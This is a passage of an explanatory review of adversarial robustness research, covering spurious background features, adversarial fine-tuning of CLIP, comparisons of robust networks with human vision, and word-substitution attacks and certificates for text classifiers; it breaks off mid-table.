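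ImageNet-9 isolates the background better. It groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a new background. One version takes the background from another picture of the same class, and the other takes it from a random picture. The background gap is the drop in accuracy from the first version to the second. Nine of the ten models with l2 adversarial training had a larger gap than the ordinary network of the same architecture, compared with five of the ten with l-infinity training. With random backgrounds, the ResNet-50 trained with an l2 limit of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy on same-class backgrounds, while an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

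The two classes in Waterbirds, the other background test, are landbirds and waterbirds. Its pictures show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water. In 95% of the training pictures the background matches the bird, while the test pictures are evenly split between matching and mismatched backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained a new final layer on these training pictures. Of the adversarially trained networks, all ten l2 models and six of the ten l-infinity models lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than the corresponding ordinary network.

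For l2 training, the evidence is consistent across both tests, and the gaps grew almost steadily with the training limit. For l-infinity training, the counts of five and six models out of ten are about what one would expect if the training made no difference. The theory predicts this contrast, since l-infinity training should favour spurious features only if they are large in scale.

Moayeri and colleagues found further evidence of this by adding noise to either the object or its surroundings and comparing how much each hurt the model's performance. On RIVAL10, which has ten classes, both kinds of adversarial training made models relatively less sensitive to the object. On Salient ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, only l2 training did so consistently. The researchers suspect that backgrounds are a smaller-scale feature when there are 1,000 classes, because a slight change can make a background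 typical of another class, but they did not measure the scale directly.

### A colour cue that makes a network harder to fool

Some researchers have argued that networks are easy to attack because they rely on spurious features that an attacker can manipulate. If so, a network trained on data with a stronger spurious feature should be less robust. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by tinting CIFAR-10 pictures, raising either the red or the green values by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the strongest version, 95% of pictures from five classes were reddish and 95% from the other five were greenish. They trained ResNet-18 networks on the tinted pictures using standard training, then attacked them on test pictures with the same tints.

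Accuracy rose as the tint became more reliable, both with and without an attack, and the benefit was up to four times as large under attack. Changing the lighting instead of the colour gave a similar result, and so did natural backgrounds in ImageNet-9. This is probably because the cue is so large. A tint of 0.25 is about 64/255, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit, so noise within that limit cannot hide it, and the tint alone narrows ten classes down to five.

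The spurious feature x₂ in Tramèr and colleagues' artificial task had the same advantage, because the attacker could not reverse its sign. Some spurious features are easy for an attacker to change and make a network more vulnerable, while others are harder to change than the core features. A network that uses one of the latter has higher robust accuracy, but only on test data where the feature still correlates with the label.

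### When perturbations reduce reliance on spurious features

In the regression problem, ordinary training gives spurious features no weight, so adversarial training can only increase their weight. Real classifiers, however, use spurious features such as backgrounds even without adversarial training. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses data in which the core feature is noisy, so an ordinary classifier also benefits from the spurious one. In this setting, adversarial perturbations can increase or decrease the weight on the spurious feature.

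There are two labels, −1 and +1. The core feature's mean always has the same sign as the label. The spurious feature's mean has that sign with probability ζ and the opposite sign otherwise. To keep the mathematics manageable, Wang and colleagues replaced adversarial training with two stages. They trained a linear classifier on clean data, used it to shift every training example against its label, and trained a second classifier on the shifted examples. They then compared the two classifiers on test data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time.

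Three cases show how the result depends on the data. In each case, the noise around each mean has variance 1, and an l-infinity attacker shifts both features by 0.1. The last two columns give the ratio of the spurious feature's weight to the core feature's weight in a linear classifier fitted by least squares.

| Spurious feature right (ζ) | Core mean | Spurious mean | Relative weight before | Relative weight after |
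|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 1 | 2 | 1.02 | 1.07 |

In the 70% case, the attack lowers the core feature's mean from 1 to 0.9, a loss of 10%. The spurious feature points the right way in 70% of examples and the wrong way in 30%, so its mean is only 0.4. The attack lowers this to 0.3, a loss of 25%, so the second classifier relies on the spurious feature less. When the spurious feature is nearly always right and is easier to read than the core feature, as in the bottom row, the core feature loses the larger share of its mean and reliance on the spurious feature grows.

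Wang and colleagues found these same conditions. Training with l-infinity perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced test data when the bias was moderate, and even under strong bias if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. Training with l2 perturbations gave no consistent improvement. An l2 attacker moves each feature in proportion to its weight. In all three cases above, this removes a larger share of the core feature's contribution than of the spurious feature's.

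Standard adversarial training of a linear classifier, with new perturbations at every step, gave matching results. All the experiments used artificial data with two features, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable the features of real photographs are. The analysis still offers a possible explanation for a result that Moayeri and colleagues could not explain with their own theory. In their additional tests with a wider version of ResNet-50, some models with l-infinity training relied on backgrounds less than the ordinary network did.

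### Bird songs recorded in the wild

Adversarial training can also improve accuracy under a real shift. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that people had made of individual birds, usually with little background noise. They tested the networks on recordings from microphones left outdoors, where wind, other species and different equipment change the sound. The networks' input was a spectrogram of each recording, a picture of how loud each pitch is over time.

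During training, the attack could change each spectrogram value by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers chose this limit because it worked well on a separate set of outdoor recordings. They measured performance with class mean average precision, which is 1 if a network ranks every recording that contains a species above every recording that does not. Across seven test sets, adversarial training raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard convolutional network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for one that compares sounds with learned examples. The second network's score rose from 0.25 to 0.32 on one especially noisy set, but did not change on the set where ordinary training already reached 0.68.

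Gains tended to be larger where the test recordings differed more from the training recordings, with a rank correlation of 0.43 for this form of training, but this is weak evidence with only seven test sets. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the altered spectrograms, because Heinrich and colleagues also perturbed the network's weights, to make it less sensitive to small changes in them, and did not test the two components separately. The network became only slightly harder to attack. On a scale where 1 means no loss of performance, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.15 under an attack with a limit of 0.01, and did not measurably improve at a limit of 0.05.

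The result is consistent with Moayeri and colleagues' findings if the effect of adversarial training depends on the kind of shift. Wind noise and poor microphones degrade the signal, much as the corruptions in ImageNet-C do, but they don't necessarily break the link between a species and its surroundings. ObjectNet and Waterbirds, by contrast, separate objects from their usual settings.

### CLIP and its adversarially fine-tuned versions

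ImageNet classifiers learn from about 1.3 million pictures and have many chances to pick up that data set's particular backgrounds. CLIP learned from much more varied material. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text.

CLIP compares vectors produced by an image encoder and a text encoder. Each training batch contains 32,768 image-text pairs, which allow about a billion pairings of an image with a text. The loss rewards high cosine similarity for the 32,768 true pairs and low similarity for the rest. To use CLIP as a classifier, a user only has to write a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class.

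CLIP can classify images without training examples from the data set in question, which is called zero-shot classification. With this method, it matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues also found that CLIP lost much less accuracy under natural distribution shifts than ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy, reducing the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted test data by up to 75%. A model that has not trained on ImageNet has less opportunity to learn clues that work only there.

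CLIP has no comparable resistance to attack. An l-infinity change of 2/255 is enough to reduce its ImageNet accuracy to zero, as Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) showed in *Robust CLIP*. They compared two ways of fine-tuning the image encoder, which means continuing its training for a short time. Both use PGD attacks on ImageNet pictures:

- TeCoA, an earlier method, trains the encoder to match each attacked picture with the text for its correct ImageNet class.
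- FARE, their own method, uses no labels. It trains the encoder to give an attacked picture the same vector that the original CLIP gave the unaltered picture.

In symbols, FARE minimises

max over z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is the original one. Both methods went through ImageNet twice, which took about 0.2% of the computation that CLIP's original training did. With a limit of 2/255 in training and testing, TeCoA reached 62.3% accuracy under attack on ImageNet and FARE reached 46.1%. FARE did better at preserving CLIP's abilities elsewhere. Over 13 other data sets, average accuracy on unaltered pictures was 73.1% for CLIP, 67.0% after FARE and 60.0% after TeCoA.

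### The audit of 22 vision-language models

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested how such models handle difficult pictures that contain no adversarial noise. The 22 models included four versions of CLIP, six adversarially fine-tuned versions (four made with FARE, two with TeCoA) and newer systems such as Google's SigLIP2.

One test was ImageNet-A, 7,500 unmodified photographs chosen because ResNet-50 networks got them wrong. People recognise about 90% of them. Another was RTA-100, 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a cat labelled "dog". The fine-tuned versions of CLIP averaged 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, both lower than ordinary CLIP, although the two groups had comparable accuracy on ImageNet. SigLIP2 did best in nearly every test.

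Misleading text was already a weakness of CLIP. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that it lowers the accuracy of CLIP models much more than that of standard classifiers. Written words often name the object in pictures from the internet, so they are a useful clue, but they mislead the model when someone attaches the wrong word. Jia and colleagues mapped the picture regions that most affected each model's answer. The fine-tuned models' maps were smoother than CLIP's, but text still shifted them away from the object.

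Moayeri and colleagues' theory suggests one reason fine-tuning might make this worse. Noise of 4/255 does little to obscure large black letters on a white label but may hide the texture of fur, so adversarial training could make a model rely less on fur and more on letters. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

### Whether lower clean accuracy explains the gap

The audit's averages combine models of different sizes, and size has a large effect on ImageNet-A scores. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) reports 30.3% for ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, while the larger ViT-L/14 scores 70.8%. A fair comparison needs models of the same size, which *Double Visual Defense* (2025) provides, with ViT-L/14 in every row and no attacks. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects.

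| Model | Training limit | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 75.5% | 70.8% | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.5% | 40.6% | 53.4% | 85.5% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.1% | 32.5% | 47.6% | 80.1% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.8% | 23.7% | 43.9% | 80.2% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 74.9% | 19.8% | 39.6% | 74.4% |

Lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures does not explain the gap. Trained with a limit of 2/255, FARE lost one percentage point on ImageNet but 30 on ImageNet-A and 15.5 on ObjectNet. TeCoA gained 4.6 points on ImageNet but lost 38 on ImageNet-A. Trained with a limit of 4/255, both did worse on ImageNet-A than the small ViT-B/32, which has only 62.1% accuracy on ImageNet.

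The fine-tuning used ImageNet pictures, though, so accuracy on ImageNet understates the losses elsewhere. On the 13 other data sets, FARE with a limit of 2/255 lost 8% of CLIP's average accuracy and TeCoA lost 18%. On ImageNet-A they lost 43% and 54%. Those losses are still much larger than the averages, but accuracy also fell sharply on some ordinary tasks. On satellite images, it fell from 62.6% to about 26% with either method. The fine-tuned models seem to have lost some of CLIP's ability to classify pictures unlike those in ImageNet, of which hard natural scenes are only one kind.

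*Double Visual Defense* attributes the losses to overfitting, because ImageNet is much less varied than CLIP's original training data. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on ImageNet makes CLIP less robust to natural shifts even without adversarial attacks. The table doesn't include a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same pictures for the same time without attacks, so it can't separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of fine-tuning on ImageNet.

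In the table, raising the limit from 2/255 to 4/255 reduced FARE's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 40.6% to 23.7% and TeCoA's from 32.5% to 19.8%, even though the pictures and the number of passes through them stayed the same. Their ImageNet accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 5.2 points, respectively. The attacks themselves must therefore cause part of the damage. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) suggests how. It found that adversarial fine-tuning makes the image encoder far less sensitive to small pixel changes, and argues that this also makes it less able to represent what a picture contains.

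More varied training data seems to prevent much of the damage. *Double Visual Defense* also describes ΔCLIP, a model trained on attacked pictures from a large internet collection throughout, not just during a short fine-tuning stage. Its accuracy is 74.8% on ImageNet, 46.1% on ImageNet-A and 63.3% on ObjectNet, and 60.0% on ImageNet under an attack of 4/255. ΔCLIP is larger than the models in the table, so it is not exactly comparable with them. An ordinary CLIP-style ViT-L/14 trained on a different internet collection has about the same accuracy as ΔCLIP on the three unattacked tests, at 72.8%, 46.5% and 59.9%. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) presents a remedy that needs less computation and recovers much of the clean accuracy that TeCoA and FARE lose, but average accuracy on unaltered pictures does not show whether a model has also recovered its accuracy on unusual scenes.

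## Whether models that see more like people are harder to fool

People can recognise a cow on a beach, and the small pixel changes that make an ordinary network fail rarely change what people see. If one visual system can handle both unusual settings and small pixel changes, semantic and adversarial robustness are compatible in principle, and a network that used the same features as people should have both.

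The claim that training against attacks makes networks more human-like needs separate evidence from the claim that making networks more human-like makes them harder to attack. A model that agreed with people on every possible image would be exactly as robust as they are, but real models resemble people only in some respects, and some of those resemblances may not make them more robust.

### Gradients that people can recognise

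A norm ball with a small limit contains mostly changes that people ignore. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that a network trained not to respond to these changes will rely on features closer to the ones people use. As evidence, they plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows the pixels that most affect a network's answer. The gradients of adversarially trained networks matched what people find relevant in a picture much better than those of ordinary networks. They also noted that this training might remove an advantage, since models may beat people on some benchmarks by using brittle features that people ignore.

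The difference is easier to see after following the gradient for many steps. Altering a picture this way to raise an ordinary network's score for "dog" usually produces a grainy version of the original. With an adversarially trained network, something like a dog appears. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomised smoothing, so it doesn't depend on adversarial training. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes it to gradients that lie along the data manifold, the thin region of image space that real pictures occupy. Following such gradients leads to another plausible picture, whereas leaving the manifold mostly adds noise.

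Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse claim. They trained networks on unaltered pictures only, with this loss:

L = cross-entropy + λ · Σ over classes t of [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ f₍t₎(x), g(x, t) ) ]

f₍t₎(x) is the network's score for class t, and g(x, t) is the direction in which picture x should change to look more like that class. The second term is small when the network's gradients point in these directions. Nobody knows the true directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simple ones point from x towards a picture of class t or the average of all training pictures of that class. A more principled one comes from a diffusion model. Networks trained this way resisted attacks about as well as adversarially trained ones, and better when training data was scarce. Closer alignment between the gradients and these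 directions went with greater robustness.

This is good evidence that a human-like property can cause robustness and not just accompany it. But the training shaped the gradient directly, and most attacks rely on the gradient, so the benefit may have little to do with human vision. The pixel-by-pixel average of all cat photographs is a poor model of how people recognise cats. Researchers also have no agreed measure of whether gradients are perceptually aligned, and judge it by eye.

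Salvatore and colleagues, who estimated how many independent directions the images a network labels "cat" vary in, go further and argue that a network cannot be fully robust until this set of images is about as narrow as the set people would label "cat". Their reason is that a set that fills most of image space lies close to every picture. In a simplified geometric model with 3,072 dimensions, the average squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rises.

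They also generated members of these sets by starting from noise and raising the class score. A few of the images from a CIFAR-10 network with 71% robust accuracy were recognisable horses, dogs and deer, while those from a network with 43% were unrecognisable. But the recognisable images came only from the classes with the narrowest sets. Even for the most robust networks, the sets averaged about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs.

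### Shape and texture

Shape bias measures one particular way of seeing like a person. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They defined

shape bias = answers that match the shape / answers that match either the shape or the texture

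People saw each picture for a fraction of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Their shape bias was 0.96, compared with 0.22 for a standard ResNet-50 and between 0.17 and 0.43 for three other networks.

The researchers then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 0.81. It was also more accurate than the standard network under every distortion they tried except blur, although it had not trained on any of them. Training on original and repainted pictures together lowered the error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3. These tests covered corruptions such as noise, fog and low contrast, not attacks.

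Adversarial training raises shape bias too. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks classified images by shape about 67% of the time, compared with about 25% for ordinary networks. Shape bias therefore seemed like a possible link between the two kinds of robustness.

Later experiments weakened the evidence that shape bias helps networks handle corrupted pictures. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), pre-training on edge maps raised shape bias but did not consistently improve performance on these pictures. Training on repainted pictures may have helped because it made the training data more varied, with shape bias as a by-product. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that networks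 with more shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise.

The measure also excludes every answer that matches neither cue. A model that picks the shape category on nine of 1,000 pictures, the texture category on one, and an unrelated category on the other 990 has a shape bias of 0.90.

### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures. Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced for comparing networks with people, measures how far their errors coincide. It uses Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

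κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. "Expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent, which is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) for accuracies p₁ and p₂.

Suppose a person labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly. The table compares three imaginary models with this person.

| Model | Correct | Both right | Both wrong | Observed | Expected | κ |
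|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| B | 80 | 64 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but only A tends to get the same pictures wrong as the person does. Model C makes no mistakes, and its error consistency (κ) is also zero. Error consistency rewards matching human errors as well as human successes, so a model with perfect accuracy cannot also have a high κ on the same pictures.

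In the 2020 experiments, the error consistency between 16 standard ImageNet networks and people was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The networks' errors matched one another more closely than people's errors did. A network designed to imitate the primate visual system, CORnet-S, made much the same errors as an ordinary ResNet-50.

### A survey of 118 models

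Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether more human-like models are more secure. They took 118 models and their scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library that compares vision models with brains and behaviour. Neural benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the primate visual cortex. Behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with people's. Engineering benchmarks measure performance on tasks such as recognising distorted pictures, so they test ability more than likeness to people.

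The researchers then attacked each model with AutoAttack at l-infinity limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. They chose limits well below the usual 4/255 for ImageNet because larger attacks would have reduced too many models to near-zero accuracy, making them hard to compare.

Average neural scores explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy, a correlation of about 0.36. Average behavioural scores explained 7.1%, and only at the smallest limit. Engineering scores explained the most, up to 27%, except at the largest limit. Many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger limits.

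A few benchmarks predicted robustness much better. Some compare a model's activity with the responses of early visual areas to natural textures. Others use pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and models that chose the shape more often tended to be more robust. Hoak and colleagues describe these latter benchmarks as measuring a preference for texture, but models score higher on them by choosing the shape, so the result supports the older idea that shape bias and robustness are correlated.

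The correlation between shape bias and adversarial robustness doesn't show that shape bias protects a model. Adversarial training raises both, so any adversarially trained networks in the sample would strengthen the correlation even if shape bias had no effect. There were also 318 correlations to choose from, one for each of 106 benchmarks at each of three perturbation limits.

Hoak and colleagues suspect that masked gradients exaggerated the robustness of networks whose first layers simulate the primary visual cortex, which had seemed more robust than ordinary networks. They had to leave seven of these networks out of their survey because AutoAttack would not run on them.

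### Raising the likeness scores

The averages may be weak partly because a model can become more like people in ways that have little to do with resisting attacks. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) raised both shape bias and error consistency without any training. They blurred the test pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and compared its answers with those of people who had seen the pictures unblurred.

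| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP with blurring | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |

Imagen is an image generator that researchers have also used as a classifier. Earlier work suggested that it resembled people because it had learned to generate pictures. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail much as blurring does. Shrinking OpenCLIP's input to the same size raised OpenCLIP's error consistency to 0.35. The best blur roughly matches the detail that human vision picks up in a 200-millisecond glimpse.

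The blurred model became more human-like partly by becoming less accurate. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency on this benchmark peaks at 0.674, when accuracy is 67%, and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

Blurring may weaken fine-grained noise, but an attacker who knows about the blur can compute gradients through it and use coarser patterns. There is little reason to expect blurring's effect on robustness to match its effect on shape bias. CLIP models had some of the best scores for likeness to human vision before this work, yet the original CLIP has almost no resistance to attack. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images CLIP matches strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" vary in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. The figure was about the same when the caption was a string of random letters.

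In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) tested the role of generative training while keeping the architecture and data fixed. Discriminative training teaches a network which label belongs to a picture, and generative training teaches it which pictures are likely. The team trained 11 versions of a network with a mixing weight α between 0 (purely discriminative) and 1 (purely generative).

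An intermediate mix came closest to people on each of six comparisons. The best α was about 0.3 for matching which parts of a picture people rely on, and about 0.8 for matching how their answers divide on ambiguous pictures. No single mix was the most human-like in every respect, which makes it harder to say what a general link between human-likeness and robustness would mean. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that a human-like model may not be robust, since it can copy human errors too.

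Even on a single measure, the ranking of models depends on how difficult the pictures are. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grade each distortion by its effect on people:

score = (mean logit on distorted pictures − mean logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation on undistorted pictures

The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)). If accuracy falls from 95% to 80% and the standard deviation is 0.5, the score is (1.39 − 2.94)/0.5 = −3.1. The score makes it possible to compare fog-like loss of contrast with blur, although their settings have no common unit.

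The scores fell into four groups, from almost undistorted pictures to pictures on which people did no better than chance. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, a newer architecture that compares all parts of a picture with one another. Under severe distortion, the order reversed. Vision-language models such as CLIP matched people well under both moderate and severe distortion, but no model matched people as closely as people matched one another. An average over all levels could favour either architecture, depending on how many severe distortions it includes.

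### Images made to divide robust models

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared robust classifiers with people on controversial stimuli, which are images made so that two models disagree about them. They used four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all adversarially trained with an l-infinity limit of 4/255. They made the images as follows:

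1. Choose two classifiers and give each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Use BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, to turn a list of random numbers and a blend of the two classes into a picture.
3. Add −log of the first classifier's probability for "lion" to −log of the second's for "race car". The sum is close to zero only if both classifiers are confident in their own target.
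4. Lower this sum with an evolutionary search, which tries 22 variants in each round and moves towards the better ones.
5. Repeat from different starting points and keep the three images that divide the classifiers most sharply.

The search needs no gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect it. With six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes, it produced 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two target classes, with ten judging each image. Many images looked odd, but people largely agreed on how to classify them.

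| Who or what predicts a person's answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images made to divide them from another model | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same classifiers, on images made for other pairs | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | 60.7–73.2% |
| One other person | 81.3% |
| The majority of the nine other people | 85.9% |

The scores in the first row are all close to 50%, as they would be if people were guessing, partly because of the design. The two target classifiers always disagree, so each answer matches exactly one of them, and the four scores have to average about 50%. Individual scores could still have been much further from 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgements followed one of the classifiers, that classifier scored about 86%. With real people, none of the four was clearly closer to human judgements than the others.

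The 17 other classifiers are a better test of the general gap between classifiers and people, because the search did not target them. They came from the top of the RobustBench list for ImageNet, and on average they agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less often than another person did. Agreement had no statistically significant rank correlation with robustness, measured as accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, or with model size or clean accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15.

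With 17 models, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance. The models were also all among the most robust available, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether robust models are closer to people than ordinary ones. An earlier study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, described by Reznik and colleagues, suggests that they are. In tests using MNIST and CIFAR-10, people saw images designed to make an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one disagree, and they tended to agree with the adversarially trained network.

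### What norm-bounded training leaves open

A defender of adversarial training can reply that it was never meant to guarantee human-like answers on such images, and Reznik and colleagues accept this. Training with a limit of 4/255 directly constrains a classifier's answers only near natural pictures. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture by 4/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the picture an l2 distance of about 6, while two pictures of random noise are about 158 apart.

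This also explains why a higher RobustBench score need not mean closer agreement with people. The benchmark tests only how stable a classifier is around photographs, and two equally stable classifiers can still divide the space between those photographs differently.

The reply defends adversarial training but weakens the hopeful view. If robust training had taught a network the features that people use, the network should also have agreed with people on unfamiliar images that they classify consistently. A partial overlap between the features used by robust networks and those used by people fits the evidence better. Following a robust network's gradients produces recognisable dogs, but the network doesn't draw the line between a lion and a race car where people do.

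### Whether people can be fooled too

The hopeful view also assumes that people are robust, and the evidence for that is incomplete. People sometimes change their label for a picture attacked within the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Reznik and colleagues also cite experiments in which images optimised to steer adversarially trained networks changed both people's judgements and activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. These experiments support the idea that robust networks and people share some features, because the same images affect both.

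Attacks on human vision are indirect because an attacker cannot compute the gradient of a person's visual system or query it thousands of times, as they can with a network. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte has suggested that biological visual systems may also have weak points, which stay hidden because it is so hard to target one observer.

The four classifiers' agreement with people was around 50% on controversial images that targeted them and 65% to 72% on those that did not. Nobody searched for images that would divide one participant from the others, so it is fairer to compare people with untargeted classifiers. That gap is 14 points, compared with about 31 on the targeted images. If people seem more robust partly because they were not targeted, a perfect software copy of human vision would be easier to fool than a person, because an attacker could compute its gradients.

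## Meaning-preserving changes in text

Text is discrete, so an attacker cannot nudge a word slightly along the gradient, as they can a pixel. The smallest edit to a sentence replaces one character or word with another. Readers can usually see the edit, and it may reverse the meaning. Tests of robustness in language therefore need a different set of allowed perturbations from tests on images, and researchers disagree about what that set should include.

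### Why the norm ball fails for words

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. In principle, engineers could draw a norm ball around each embedding and require the model to give the same answer everywhere inside it. *The King Is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2022) argues that much language research has borrowed this idea from work on images, although it covers only a narrow range of what happens in language.

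Almost every point in a ball around a word's embedding corresponds to no word, so a model can fail a robustness test at a point that no written text could produce. The ball can also contain words with different meanings, because embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, and "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts. Suppose "good" is at (1.0, 0.5), "bad" at (0.9, 0.2) and "excellent" at (1.5, 0.7). By the l-infinity norm, "bad" is 0.3 from "good" and "excellent" is 0.5 away. Any ball around "good" that reaches "excellent" therefore also contains "bad", and a model that gives the same answer throughout the ball will treat "good" and "bad" alike.

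A ball defined by word substitutions also excludes most paraphrases. A reader would take "the movie was good" and "an enjoyable thriller" as similar verdicts, but replacing words one for one cannot turn a four-word sentence into a three-word phrase.

### Synonym substitution

Most attacks on text classifiers avoid the empty space between words by choosing from a list of substitutes:

1. For each word, list candidates from a dictionary, from nearby embeddings or from a language model's guesses at the missing word.
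2. Decide which words to replace first, usually those that matter most to the classifier's answer.
3. Replace them one at a time, rejecting any replacement that fails an automatic check of meaning or grammar.
4. Stop when the classifier changes its answer.

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) uses the film review "I highly recommend it" to show how synonym substitution can change a text's meaning. WordNet, a database of English words, lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. When "recommend" means to express a good opinion, its synonym is "commend". When it means to push for something, its synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". An attack that ignores senses accepts all three. "I highly commend it" is still praise, but "I highly urge it" hardly works as a review, so a classifier that changes its prediction for that sentence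 has not clearly made a mistake.

Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word substitutions made by a WordNet-based attack on BERT, a 2018 language model, fine-tuned to sort news by topic. Only about 20% of the substitutes were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% matched a different sense of the original word. Choosing substitutes from nearby embeddings was worse. A word's 30 nearest neighbours included an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, even in an embedding space adjusted to keep antonyms apart.

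Those counts may overstate the problem, because WordNet does not list every suitable substitute, and a football report with one clumsy word still belongs in the sports category. But if most of an attack's substitutions change the meaning, its success rate is weak evidence about robustness to meaning-preserving changes.

### Certificates for substitutions

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained classifiers whose answers they could prove stable for many texts. Their perturbation set contains every combination of permitted substitutes:

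B(x) = { x′ : each word x′₍i₎ is in S(x, i) }

S(x, i) contains the original word at position i and its permitted substitutes. The substitutes are chosen from the word's eight nearest neighbours in the adjusted space, and each must leave the sentence plausible. A typical film review in the data has about 10³¹ variants, too many to try individually, so the method calculates with ranges, as for images.

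A simple classifier might give each word a score and call a review positive if the total is above zero. In "I highly recommend it", "I" and "it" score 0, "highly" scores 0.3 and "recommend" scores 0.9. If "strongly" (0.2) can replace "highly" and "commend" (0.4) can replace "recommend", the total ranges from 0.6 to 1.2. This range is a certificate, or proof, that the answer stays positive under these substitutions. If "urge" (−0.6) can also replace "recommend", the lowest total is −0.4 and there is no certificate. Engineers could get one by training the classifier to score "urge" as praise, but that would make it less accurate on reviews where the word isn't praise.

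Jia and colleagues trained small networks to keep even the worst possible total score on the correct side of the decision boundary, and then attacked them. The table gives accuracy under attack on film reviews and on sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

| Training | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 41% |
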